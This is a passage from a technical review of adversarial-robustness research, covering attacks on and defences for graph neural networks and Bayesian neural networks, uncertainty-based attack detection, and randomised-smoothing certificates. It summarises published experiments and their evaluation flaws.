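Ngo and colleagues assumed a different attacker from Mujkanovic and colleagues, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Mujkanovic and colleagues found GNNGuard, like the other six defences, less robust than its designers had reported. Ngo and colleagues wanted to imitate practical conditions, in which neither side knows the other's model or strategy, so they left out attacks designed to get around a defence's core mechanism, such as those that add only links between nodes similar enough to pass GNNGuard's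 filter.

They did run one adaptive test, which computed PR-BCD directly on the defended networks instead of on a surrogate. This made only a marginal difference. But GNNGuard's similarity cut-off can block the gradients that PR-BCD needs, which is why the earlier attack had to move the cut-off. Without that change, an attack may gain little from access to the defended network, so the small difference is weak evidence that GNNGuard would resist an attack tailored to it.

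The results for L1D-RND, the benchmark's simple baseline, also suggest that the standard attacks were poorly suited to the defences. On homophilic graphs, this gradient-free attack was usually the weakest of the seven against undefended networks. Against defended networks, however, it caused the most errors in 19 of 45 evasion tests and 18 of 45 poisoning tests. Against GNNGuard on PubMed, it changed the prediction for 6.5% of targets, compared with between 2.5% and 4.3% for the six more elaborate attacks.

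Ngo and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt how much progress attack research has made. It also limits what we can conclude from the GNNGuard result. An attack that optimises its choice of edges should beat one that chooses them by a simple rule, unless it optimises against a different network from the one it attacks. The 5% figure is a reasonable estimate of the risk from somebody who uses a published attack without knowing about GNNGuard, but only a lower bound on the error rate for an attacker who does know.

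The score can also mislead when a defence discards the graph's edges. On Chameleon, a heterophilic network of Wikipedia pages, GNNGuard deleted every existing edge, and misclassification was zero under all seven attacks. The model could then use only each page's own features, which makes it over-robust if the links carry useful information. The score does not measure any accuracy lost by deleting the edges, because it counts only nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack.

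RUNG was the best defence on heterophilic graphs, but it was much more vulnerable to poisoning than to evasion. With one edge per target, FGA changed the undefended GCN's predictions for 62% of targets on both Chameleon and Squirrel, another Wikipedia network. With RUNG, the figure was below 2% on both graphs for evasion, but 16% on Chameleon and 21% on Squirrel for poisoning.

The choice of attacks was not wholly neutral either, since four of the benchmark's five authors had developed GOttack, one of the seven attacks. But none of them designed GNNGuard, and they state that the benchmark was not meant to rank attacks.

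### Adversarial training and the memorised graph

Mujkanovic and colleagues did not test adversarial training, the most durable defence for image models. An adaptive poisoning attack on it would take a great deal of computation, because the attacker would have to differentiate through a training run that itself contains many attacks. They also suspected that earlier gains on graphs came from other techniques used alongside it. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, also largely from the TUM group, confirmed this in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) and traced the problem to transductive evaluation.

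In the earlier tests, the network trained on a clean graph that already contained the test nodes. The attacker then changed the edges of that same graph. A trivial defence gets a perfect robustness score in this setting:

1. Train any GNN on the clean graph and store a copy of the graph.
2. At test time, discard the graph supplied by the user and classify the nodes in the stored copy.

A network that classifies nodes using a stored copy of the clean graph keeps its clean accuracy, say 80%, under any attack, even one that rewires every edge. Gosch and colleagues proved that this defence is an optimal solution to the transductive adversarial training problem, provided that the underlying network has the lowest possible error on the clean graph. But in a citation graph, the stored copy doesn't help classify a paper published later, because it contains neither that paper nor its links.

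Nobody would deliberately build such a defence, but a network can learn something similar through self-training. In self-training, one network predicts labels for all the unlabelled nodes, and a second network trains on those predictions and the known labels. Because the unlabelled nodes here include the test nodes, the second network can learn the label that the first gave each test node on the clean graph.

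On Cora, with 10% of the edges changed, self-training accounted for most of the robustness that earlier researchers had credited to adversarial training. Adversarial training alone sometimes made a GCN less robust. Combining the two made a more flexible network almost perfectly robust when the budget for edge changes during training equalled the number of edges in the graph. This happened because the network had memorised which predicted label went with each node's features and ignored the edges.

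Gosch and colleagues therefore moved to an inductive setting, in which the training graph excludes the validation and test nodes. They also used networks that can learn how much weight to give to nearby and distant nodes. One of these, GPRGNN, computes its class scores as

γ₀H + γ₁ÂH + γ₂Â²H + … + γ_KÂᴷH

where H is the output of a small network that processes each node's own features, and Â is the matrix from the GCN. Training sets the coefficients γ₀ to γ_K. The first applies to the node itself, the second to its immediate neighbourhood, and later ones to nodes further away. A GCN has no such freedom, so it is less able to adjust when attacks make some of these sources unreliable.

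GPRGNN can learn to rely too little on a graph's links. On a small social network, it learned to ignore them almost completely when the training attack was limited only by a total budget, which allows extreme changes to individual nodes.

Gosch and colleagues therefore designed LR-BCD, a version of PR-BCD that also limits the changes to each node. After each gradient step, it goes through the candidate flips from most to least promising and accepts each one only as far as the total budget and the budgets of both nodes allow. On all graphs but one, they set each node's budget at half its number of links, rounded down. This allows no changes to a node with only one link, although changes elsewhere in the graph may still affect it.

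With this limit, GPRGNN learned to resist attacks while still using the links. These are the accuracies on Citeseer before and after an attack with a total budget of 25% of the test nodes' edges:

| Network | Attack used in training | Clean | Under LR-BCD | Under PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | None | 72.0% | 45.3% | 38.0% |
| GCN | LR-BCD | 71.8% | 56.2% | 46.1% |
| Soft-Median | None | 72.9% | 61.5% | 52.6% |
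| GPRGNN | None | 74.2% | 50.8% | 45.9% |
| GPRGNN | LR-BCD | 73.7% | 70.1% | 60.9% |
| GPRGNN | PR-BCD | 72.6% | 68.5% | 64.3% |

Robustness depended on both the training and the architecture. Adversarial training with LR-BCD raised accuracy under the same attack by 19.3 points for GPRGNN and 10.9 points for the GCN. Without adversarial training, GPRGNN was less robust than Soft-Median. Each version of GPRGNN did best against the attack used in its training, so part of the gain is specific to that attack.

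The benefit extended to heterophilic graphs. On Squirrel, GPRGNN trained with LR-BCD kept 33.8% accuracy under a 25% LR-BCD attack, compared with 15.8% for an ordinary GCN, but its clean accuracy was 37.8%, about four points below the GCN's.

LR-BCD and PR-BCD are stronger tests than the transfer attacks used to support most earlier claims, because they compute gradients on the defended network itself. However, Gosch and colleagues developed the defence themselves and tested it with attacks from the same family as those used to train it. An attack that searches differently might lower the scores further.

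### Graph transformers

A graph transformer lets every node draw on every other node, including nodes it shares no edge with. Information about the edges enters through the attention weights, which determine how much each node draws on the others, or through positional encodings, numbers that describe a node's place in the graph. These often depend on whole numbers, such as the number of edges a node has or the number of steps between two nodes. PGD and PR-BCD need gradients for fractional edges, so they cannot attack such a network directly.

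In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024), Foth, Gosch and colleagues replaced these components with versions that also accept fractional edges. Each replacement had to give the same result as the original on any graph without fractional edges, change continuously between such graphs, and remain fast enough to use. As in the attack on SVD-GCN, the replacements are used only to find the edge flips.

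Graphormer, one of the five attacked transformers, learns a separate row of numbers for each number of links a node can have. If fractional edges give a node 3.4 links, the attack adds 60% of the row for three links to 40% of the row for four. Graphormer also uses the length of the shortest path between nodes, so the attack gives an edge with weight w a length of 1/w. An edge with a weight of only 0.1 therefore has a length of 10 and does not create a shortcut between distant parts of the graph.

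The attacks showed that a network can be vulnerable to changed edges even when it has access to every node. On two fake-news datasets, in which the network classifies whole graphs, an attacker who injected nodes could halve a transformer's accuracy by changing 2% of the edges. In some cases, transformers were more fragile than ordinary GNNs. Foth and colleagues then found that adversarial training with the same attacks could make transformers significantly more robust than ordinary GNNs. Like the GPRGNN results, this suggests that a flexible architecture helps mainly when training includes strong attacks. The evidence again comes from the TUM group, which developed the attacks and the training method.

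### RGDM and recent adaptive tests

Designers of more recent defences have begun to include adaptive tests in their own papers. *RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Arizona State University and the company VecML, proposes a defence that adds synthetic labelled nodes to a poisoned graph. An autoencoder first compresses each node and its neighbourhood into a short row of numbers, while a learned mask leaves out suspicious edges. A diffusion model, which generates new examples by gradually removing noise, then produces more such rows. A decoder turns these rows into nodes that have features and are connected to the original graph, and a classifier trains on the enlarged graph.

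RGDM leaves the attacker's edges in the graph. On Citeseer, it added 785 edges, which reduced the malicious changes from 25% to about 20.6% of the total. Its benefit must come mainly from the extra labelled nodes and their cleaner connections.

Wang and colleagues added RGDM to SG-GSR, an existing defence that was already much more robust than a GCN. In the standard test, Metattack altered the graph without taking RGDM into account. In the stronger of their two adaptive tests, the attacker knew the whole defence, could also alter the synthetic nodes' edges, and computed gradients through the mask that selects edges. The number of flips, equal to 25% of the original edges, was the same in both tests:

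| Graph | SG-GSR, standard | With RGDM, standard | SG-GSR, adaptive | With RGDM, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.8% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 76.9% |
| Citeseer | 72.7% | 75.3% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| PolBlogs | 87.8% | 88.8% | 84.4% | 86.6% |
| PubMed | 87.2% | 88.6% | 84.6% | 86.3% |

The adaptive attack lowered accuracy with RGDM by only two to three points, and accuracy remained 1.7 to 3.2 points higher than with SG-GSR alone. RGDM improves a plain GCN much more. On Cora, it raised the GCN's accuracy under the standard attack from 47.5% to 61.4%, still far below SG-GSR's accuracy without synthetic nodes.

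The adaptive test is easier for the defence because the attacker changes the graph after RGDM has generated its nodes. A real poisoner would normally act first and could try to corrupt the generator's training data. The standard test has the realistic order, but its attacker ignores RGDM. Neither test fully covers an attacker who knows about RGDM and alters the graph before the generator trains on it.

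Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the attack may not have followed gradients through the diffusion model's whole sampling process, even though it had knowledge of the model. They used Metattack for both adaptive tests, although Mujkanovic and colleagues had often obtained stronger poisoning attacks with Meta-PGD. Wang and colleagues claim robustness only to the attacks they tried at this budget, which is as much as the results support.

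## Bayesian neural networks under attack

The graph defences were additions to an existing network. By contrast, several papers credit Bayesian neural networks with inherent robustness, meaning that they resist attacks because they average over weights, without training on attacked inputs. Averaging might cancel the gradients that an attacker follows, and disagreement among the sampled networks might reveal an altered image.

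### Sampling the networks

Results for BNNs depend partly on how researchers approximate the posterior. The studies of robustness use four methods:

- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) moves the weights like a ball rolling over a landscape shaped by the posterior, and records their values at intervals.
- Mean-field variational inference fits a separate bell curve to each weight and ignores correlations between weights.
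- Monte Carlo dropout switches off parts of the network at random during prediction as well as training, and treats each resulting network as a sample.
- Function-space variational inference fits the distribution by comparing the functions that the sampled networks compute, instead of their weights.

HMC is the usual reference because its samples follow the true posterior if it runs long enough. In practice, it is limited to networks with at most a few hundred thousand weights.

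### Gradients that cancel

Suppose two pixels have equal values in every training image, so their difference, d, is always zero. The training data then don't constrain how a network responds to d. Suppose also that a BNN consists of two sampled networks, whose scores for the correct class, relative to the only other class, are 2 + 10d and 2 − 10d. On an unaltered image, both networks give the correct class a probability of 88%.

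An attacker who faced only the second network would raise d. At d = 0.3, that network's probability for the correct class falls to 27%, so it misclassifies the image. The same change raises the first network's probability to 99%, so the average is 63% and the BNN still classifies the image correctly. The two slopes at d = 0 are equal and opposite, so a gradient attack that starts from the original image has no direction to follow.

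*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) argues that such cancellation is general. If a network fits every realistic image perfectly, its loss can rise only in directions that lead away from realistic images. For each network whose loss slopes in such a direction, another network fits the data equally well and has the opposite slope. If the posterior gives both networks the same probability, their slopes cancel when averaged. The argument assumes unlimited training data, a very large network and a prior that does not favour either network.

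In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) describe the cancellation in the earlier paper as a conjecture and prove it under different conditions. The network must be infinitely wide, with independent Gaussian priors on its weights, and its prediction must average over the true posterior. The realistic inputs must form a linear subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin. The average slope away from that subspace is then exactly zero at every point on it, however much training data there is. Slopes along the subspace vanish only if the network also fits the data well there. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately when realistic inputs form a curved surface, but they have not proved it.

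They tested the result on an artificial problem with two inputs that were always equal, as in the example. With 16 hidden units, the average slope away from the line was 0.056 for a BNN sampled with HMC and 0.434 for an ordinary network. With 512 units, these figures fell to 0.013 and 0.123, so the wider networks came closer to the theoretical limit.

Even in the infinite limit, the theorem does not certify robustness, because a zero gradient at the original image does not rule out a damaging change nearby. In the two-pixel example, raising d to 0.5 lowers the averaged probability from 88% to 52%, even though the slope at d = 0 is zero. PGD also usually starts from a random point, and the theorem covers only unaltered inputs. At d = 0.1, for example, the slopes no longer cancel, and the gradient shows that raising d further will do more damage.

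### The first experiments

Carbone and colleagues tested BNNs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which has small pictures of clothing. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also tried a random attack, which moved each pixel up or down by the full 0.1 without using a gradient. These are the accuracies on 500 images:

| Network | Random | FGSM | PGD |
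|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random changes did more damage than either gradient attack. Carbone and colleagues took this as evidence that the gradients had vanished. But a random change within the budget is also an attack, so the first network's robust accuracy on these images is at most 85.0%, regardless of PGD's result. PGD also did worse than the one-step attack in three rows. Athalye and colleagues had listed this two years earlier as one of the signs of a faulty attack.

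Bortolussi and colleagues compared networks with the same architecture, a single hidden layer of 512 units, at the same budget on MNIST:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% |
| Variational | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% |
| HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% |

This looks like the strongest evidence for inherent robustness, since the network with the most accurate posterior kept by far the most accuracy. Bortolussi and colleagues also tried ZOO, an attack that needs no access to gradients, and again found BNNs more robust. However, ZOO estimates the gradient from how the output responds to small changes in the image. If the output is flat around the original image, ZOO gets as little information about how to change the image as PGD does.

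Both papers also reported that, among more than 1,000 networks, more accurate HMC networks tended to be more robust, whereas ordinary networks showed a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. This comparison used only FGSM and measured how much the attack changed the predicted probabilities.

### Errors in the attacks

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined every paper they knew of that claimed BNNs are inherently robust, had public code and had not already been refuted. They found that the code behind the results of Carbone, Bortolussi and colleagues had three problems that weakened the attacks.

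One was numerical. The softmax function turns a network's class scores into probabilities, and these networks produced very large scores. If the correct class scores 100 more than any other, single-precision arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1, and the gradient becomes zero. This happened for a large fraction of images. Their gradients vanished because of rounding, not cancellation between networks. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the altered images on the original network.

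The code also applied softmax twice. A BNN averages probabilities, so its output has already been through softmax, but standard attack software is designed for raw scores and applies softmax again. With ten classes, a probability of 1 for the correct digit becomes about 0.23 and each of the other nine becomes about 0.09. The attack then uses probabilities much more uniform than the BNN's real prediction.

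The third problem was that the attack averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses instead of computing the gradient of the loss of their averaged prediction.

After correcting these problems, Feng and colleagues attacked the MNIST networks with 40 steps of PGD:

| Network | FGSM, reported | FGSM, re-evaluated | PGD, reported | PGD, re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 96.0% | 11.62% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
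| Variational | 93.6% | 51.45% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The fall from 97.0% to 2.19% overstates the effect of the errors, because the attack budget also seems to have changed. Carbone and colleagues used a budget of 0.1, while Feng and colleagues' appendix gives 0.3, the usual limit for MNIST, for their attack on these networks. A larger budget would lower accuracy even if the original code had been correct. Feng and colleagues also tested their own Bayesian and ordinary networks at several smaller budgets and found no marked advantage for the Bayesian ones. Those networks differed from those in the earlier papers, so the tests do not show how accurate the HMC network would be under a correct attack at 0.1.

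Feng and colleagues do not contest the theorem, but they object that it does not seem to explain the experimental results, which came from finite networks and faulty attacks. The faults in the attacks may also have affected the link between accuracy and robustness, since a network with more extreme scores could be more accurate and also have more gradients rounded to zero.

Another paper they examined, by Jiaru Zhang and colleagues (2021), proposed an extra training penalty to make BNNs more robust. Its attack computed each gradient on a single randomly sampled network, and its PGD step size was at least 10,000, although the whole budget was below 1. At a budget of 0.16 on MNIST, accuracy was 11.38% under the original PGD attack and 4.22% under a corrected one.

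### Attacking the averaged prediction

For M sampled networks that give the correct class probabilities p₁ to p_M, an attacker could try to raise either of two quantities:

average loss = −(log p₁ + … + log p_M)/M

loss of the average = −log[(p₁ + … + p_M)/M]

Because the logarithm is concave, the average loss of the individual networks is never smaller than the loss of their averaged prediction, which is what the user receives. An attack can therefore raise the average loss without changing the averaged prediction much.

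The difference appears in an example with two classes and two sampled networks, which assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 to the correct class. A network's margin is the correct class's score minus the other class's score. Slightly lowering the margin raises that network's own loss at a rate of 1 − p, where p is its probability for the correct class. The average loss therefore weights the two margins in the ratio 0.1 to 0.8, or 1 to 8. The loss of the average probability weights them by p(1 − p), which gives 0.09 to 0.16, or about 1 to 1.8.

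An attack on the average loss thus puts most of its effort into the network that is already wrong. Suppose the attacker can make only one of two changes. Change A lowers the first network's margin by 0.9, and change B lowers the second network's margin by 0.3:

| | First network | Second network | Average | Rise in average loss | Rise in loss of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | – | – |
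| Change A | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Change B | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

An attacker who maximises the average loss chooses change B, which leaves the BNN's prediction correct, while one who maximises the loss of the average prediction chooses change A, which makes it wrong. On graphs, an attacker who maximises cross-entropy similarly wastes budget on nodes that the network already misclassifies.

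Feng and colleagues recommend attacking the loss of the average, and checking throughout the attack that the gradients are not close to zero. If a BNN still appears robust at a very large budget, they suggest attacking an ordinary network that uses one fixed sample of the weights.

### Bayesian and ordinary networks on CIFAR-10

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks and gave the attacker full access to the weights and the posterior. On CIFAR-10, all the networks had the same 18-layer ResNet architecture, and the budget was the standard 8/255:

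| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.46% | 23.95% | 4.74% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.12% | 26.45% | 4.23% |
| Mean-field variational | 94.75% | 37.17% | 5.25% |
| Function-space variational | 93.48% | 43.85% | 5.18% |

Under FGSM, the function-space network looks almost 20 points more robust than the ordinary one. Under PGD, that advantage shrinks to less than half a point, and every network does worse than the 10% expected from random guessing. A study of these networks that used only FGSM could have reported a large Bayesian benefit.

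HMC needs too much computation for a network of this size, so Feng and colleagues tested it on a small convolutional network with about 100,000 weights. Under PGD, the HMC network's accuracy was 0.57% on MNIST and 6.73% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 1.10% and 8.02% for an ordinary network of the same design. This is strong evidence that small Bayesian networks are not inherently robust. The robustness of large Bayesian networks with accurate posteriors remains untested.

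### Examples made for a different network

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks* (2021), Pang, Cheng and colleagues reported large gains for BNNs on photographs of German traffic signs. Under PGD with a budget of 0.10, an ordinary convolutional network was 2.4% accurate, while the Bayesian versions were 73% to 79% accurate. When the task was to detect whether satellite images contained an aircraft, the corresponding accuracies were 1.8% for the ordinary network and 21% to 28% for the Bayesian versions.

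Pang and colleagues computed all the attacks on the ordinary network and then tested the BNNs on the same altered images. They call PGD a white-box attack, which is accurate for the ordinary network, but it was a transfer attack for the BNNs.

The results therefore reflect how well the images transfer from one network to another. The images would probably lose some of their effect even between two ordinary networks, because the networks learn different weights. Testing the images on a second ordinary network, trained from another random start, would have shown how much of the gain came from Bayesian averaging. If that network had also kept about 75% accuracy on the traffic signs, the averaging would have contributed little.

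The experiment does describe one realistic situation, in which the attacker has a similar ordinary model but cannot query the BNN. Even then, the BNN did not withstand large changes to the images. An attack called SPSA, which changed the most altered pixel by 0.29 on average instead of 0.10, reduced every network's accuracy on the traffic signs to below 4%.

Pang and colleagues also found that making only the final classifying layers Bayesian gave roughly the same resistance as a fully Bayesian network. This would save training time, but the evidence for the finding comes from the same transferred images.

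### Uncertainty as an alarm

Even a BNN that misclassifies an attacked image might be useful if it also gave a warning. Its total uncertainty has two parts:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each network's prediction) + model uncertainty

H is the entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Suppose "dog" is the only alternative to "cat" in the earlier example, where three sampled networks gave "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The average probability of 0.6 has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The networks' own entropies average 0.55 bits, so the remaining 0.42 bits are model uncertainty, which comes from disagreement between the networks. If all three networks had given 0.6, the total entropy would be the same but the model uncertainty would be zero.

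Attacked images should raise model uncertainty if they lie where the training data allow the networks to make different predictions. In the two-pixel example, raising d to 0.3 produced predictions of 99% and 27%. Smith and Gal reported in 2018 that model uncertainty could help detect attacks on a 50-layer ResNet that used Monte Carlo dropout to tell cats from dogs.

Feng and colleagues found that this result, too, depended on errors in the code. The test applied softmax twice and left some layers in training mode, so they rescaled their inputs using statistics of the current batch. Clean, noisy and attacked images went through in separate batches, so these statistics could have indicated which kind of image the network was receiving. The test also cut off the noisy images' pixel values at 1, although the scale ran to 255, which made these images nearly identical and the network wrongly confident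 about them. With the errors corrected, detection was no better than chance. A stronger attack reduced the network's accuracy to 2% and also fooled the detector.

That attack was a variant of PGD+, which Feng and colleagues designed for detectors. PGD+ uses 40 steps to make the prediction wrong and another 40 to lower its uncertainty, while staying within the same budget around the original image. It does not need the true label.

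To measure detection, they mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones and computed the accuracy on the rest. They repeated this for every rejection rate from 0% to 99% and took the mean. If the network classifies all the clean images correctly and all the attacked ones wrongly, random rejection scores 50%. A perfect detector scores about 85%, and one that rejects every clean image before any attacked one scores about 15%. Feng and colleagues give these limits as 87.5% and 12.5%, which would be right only if accuracy changed linearly with the rejection rate. If a detector rejects 25 clean images from a set of 50 clean and 50 attacked, 25 of the remaining 75 are classified correctly, so the accuracy is 33%, whereas a linear change would give 25%.

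They used the same score for semantic-shift detection, in which half the images come from a different dataset and belong to none of the classes that the network knows. For MNIST, the foreign images were clothing, and for CIFAR-10 they were photographs of house numbers. The attacker altered only the foreign images, to make the network more certain about them. The table shows the scores for both tasks:

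| Network | Attacked images, FGSM | Attacked images, PGD+ | Foreign images, unaltered | Foreign images, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 86.7% | 60.2% | 83.9% | 47.2% |
| MNIST, dropout | 83.3% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| MNIST, mean-field | 75.0% | 20.3% | 83.9% | 18.0% |
| MNIST, function-space | 88.5% | 17.5% | 84.1% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 77.0% | 19.7% | 77.5% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10, mean-field | 82.4% | 19.9% | 79.2% | 15.3% |
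| CIFAR-10, function-space | 85.2% | 20.1% | 80.5% | 15.2% |

Rejecting images by uncertainty worked well against unaltered foreign images and fairly well against FGSM. Against stronger attacks, the approximate methods did much worse than random rejection because the networks were more certain about the altered images than about the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the score for attacked foreign images fell to about the lowest possible value.

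Ordinary PGD often defeated detection of attacked images, even though it is not designed to reduce uncertainty. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the detection scores to between 20% and 23%. This happens because raising the loss of the sampled networks' average prediction pushes them all towards the same wrong class, and model uncertainty is low when the networks agree.

Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing, but HMC is a partial exception. Its score of 60.2% on MNIST is better than chance, although its score on Fashion-MNIST fell to 41.3% under PGD+. A more accurate posterior may therefore preserve some useful uncertainty under attack, but the advantage was small and did not hold on both datasets.

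### Steering the whole prediction

PGD+ combines two separate attacks. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) presents a more general method. The attacker chooses a target predictive distribution, which may be wrong and confident, or correct but very uncertain. The attack then searches for a small change to the input that brings the model's predictive distribution as close as possible to the target. The method also applies to regression, where the model predicts a number and there is no wrong class to aim for.

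For a target label y, the gradient that this attack follows is

−(average of ∇p(y)) / (average of p(y))

where both averages run over the posterior. It is the gradient of the loss of the average, which explains why averaging the networks' separate gradients gives a different answer. In practice, the attacker estimates both averages from a limited number of sampled networks, and the ratio of two such estimates is biased. Arce and colleagues remove the bias by combining estimates from samples of different sizes. Feng and colleagues defeated their networks with only ten samples per step and no such correction, so the bias may matter little when the aim is simply to cause errors.

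A simpler version of the attack moves one chosen quantity, such as the mean prediction, towards a target value. Both versions require only samples from the model's posterior, so they also work with approximate inference. Arce and colleagues report that the attacks were particularly effective against uncertainty estimates. They consider the robustness of Bayesian methods still under debate, and cite Feng and colleagues as evidence that it is not guaranteed.

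### Adversarial training for BNNs

Even if averaging alone does not make a network robust, it might improve adversarial training. In 2018, Liu and colleagues combined the two in a method called Adv-BNN, which learns a bell curve for each weight while training on attacked images. They reported that the resulting network was more robust than an ordinary network trained adversarially.

Their attack drew one new set of weights at each PGD step. The gradient for a single sample may point in an unrepresentative direction, so successive steps can work against each other. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, averaged the gradient over several samples at each step instead. He also tuned the ordinary network to make it a stronger baseline. These are his results on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, at two L∞ budgets:

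| Network and attack | Clean | Budget 0.035 | Budget 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, adversarially trained | 53.9% | 30.6% | 10.8% |
| Adv-BNN, one sample per step | 59.9% | 37.6% | 21.1% |
| Adv-BNN, averaged gradients | 59.9% | 30.3% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN trained and attacked with averaged gradients | 53.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

Adv-BNN's advantage under attack disappeared once the attacker averaged the gradients. When trained with the stronger attack, Adv-BNN did slightly better than the ordinary network, but Zimmermann considers the difference small enough that the choice of training settings could explain it. He tested only on STL-10 because the published code for the other datasets had problems.

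At the smaller budget, the original Adv-BNN matched the ordinary network's robust accuracy and was six points more accurate on clean images. This advantage could come from Bayesian training, or from tuning the ordinary network for robustness at the expense of clean accuracy. Zimmermann's attack averages the gradients of separate losses, which is weaker than attacking the loss of the averaged prediction, so Adv-BNN's true robust accuracy could be lower than he reported.

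Feng and colleagues raise a more basic objection to this kind of training. Variational inference approximates the posterior given the observed data, but adversarial training replaces those data with attacked images that change as the network learns, so the result no longer approximates the original posterior. This need not matter if the only goal is higher robust accuracy, but it matters more if the BNN is meant to give meaningful uncertainty estimates. The earlier work on adversarially trained BNNs did not test those estimates under attack.

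Two papers from 2025 address parts of this problem. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* uses a generalised form of Bayesian inference to define a robust posterior, replacing the usual measure of fit with its worst value under attack. This posterior consistently improved robustness in the paper's experiments, but they concern linear regression, whose posterior is far simpler than a neural network's.

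*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) treats an attacker of neural networks as a random process that alters the inputs, and trains variational BNNs on samples from that process. One version takes a single PGD step and adds Gaussian noise, while another mixes several attacks of different strengths. The tests include PGD+ and an attack that maximises uncertainty, and measure the quality of the predicted probabilities as well as accuracy. However, the mixed version also uses PGD+ in training, so its results against PGD+ do not show how well it would resist an unfamiliar attack on its uncertainty.

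## Certificates for the three families

Many of the defences described so far lost most of their apparent robustness when someone designed a better attack. A certificate can't fail this way, because it proves that no change within the budget alters a prediction.

Exact methods determine for each input whether a damaging change exists. Conservative methods either prove that none exists or give no answer, and they give no answer for some inputs that are in fact robust. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, reported that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes), so large networks need conservative methods.

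### Randomised smoothing for images

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an image and adds Gaussian noise to each. The noise is an independent random number for every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. An ordinary network classifies all the copies, and the most common answer becomes the final prediction. The certificate applies to this final prediction, not to the ordinary network's own prediction.

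The noisy copies form a cloud around the image. If an attacker moves the image a short distance, the cloud moves with it. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the votes can change only a little.

To see how much, suppose there are two classes, the network assigns a share pA of the copies to class A, and the attacker shifts the image by an L2 distance r. The proof makes no assumptions about the network, so it must cover the one for which this shift lowers class A's share the most. That network separates the classes with a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Only the noise along the direction of the shift then affects which class a copy is assigned to, and that noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

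For a share pA of the copies to fall on class A's side, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(pA) from the original image. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, and Φ does the reverse. The shift brings the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by r, so class A's share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ)

This stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). For any number of classes, Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer stays the same under every L2 change smaller than

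R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where pB is the runner-up's share. If σ is 0.5, pA is 90% and pB is 5%, the two Φ⁻¹ values are 1.28 and −1.64, and R is 0.73. They also proved that these two shares alone can't justify a larger radius.

Nobody can compute the shares exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower confidence limit on its share, then assigned the rest of the share to the runner-up. If the limit is 50% or less, the method abstains. The chance of a false certificate was at most 0.1% per image, and each certificate took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Sampling also caps the radius at about 3.8σ, because the confidence limit is 99.993% even if all 100,000 copies receive the same class.

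Certified accuracy is the share of images that the method both classifies correctly and certifies. On 500 ImageNet images, with a ResNet-50 as the underlying network, it was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, which makes images harder to classify. Raising the noise level σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 67% to 44%.

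Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images because an ordinary network classifies such images badly. Denoised smoothing, which *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes as a practical way to avoid training a model from scratch, removes most of the noise from each noisy copy of an image before an existing network classifies it. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a ready-made diffusion model to remove the noise and reached 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5.

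### Separate noise for adding and deleting edges

Gaussian noise is poorly suited to graphs. Flipping a single edge is an L2 change of 1, so a radius of 0.73 doesn't cover one flip. The noise would also give a random weight to each of the millions of unconnected node pairs.

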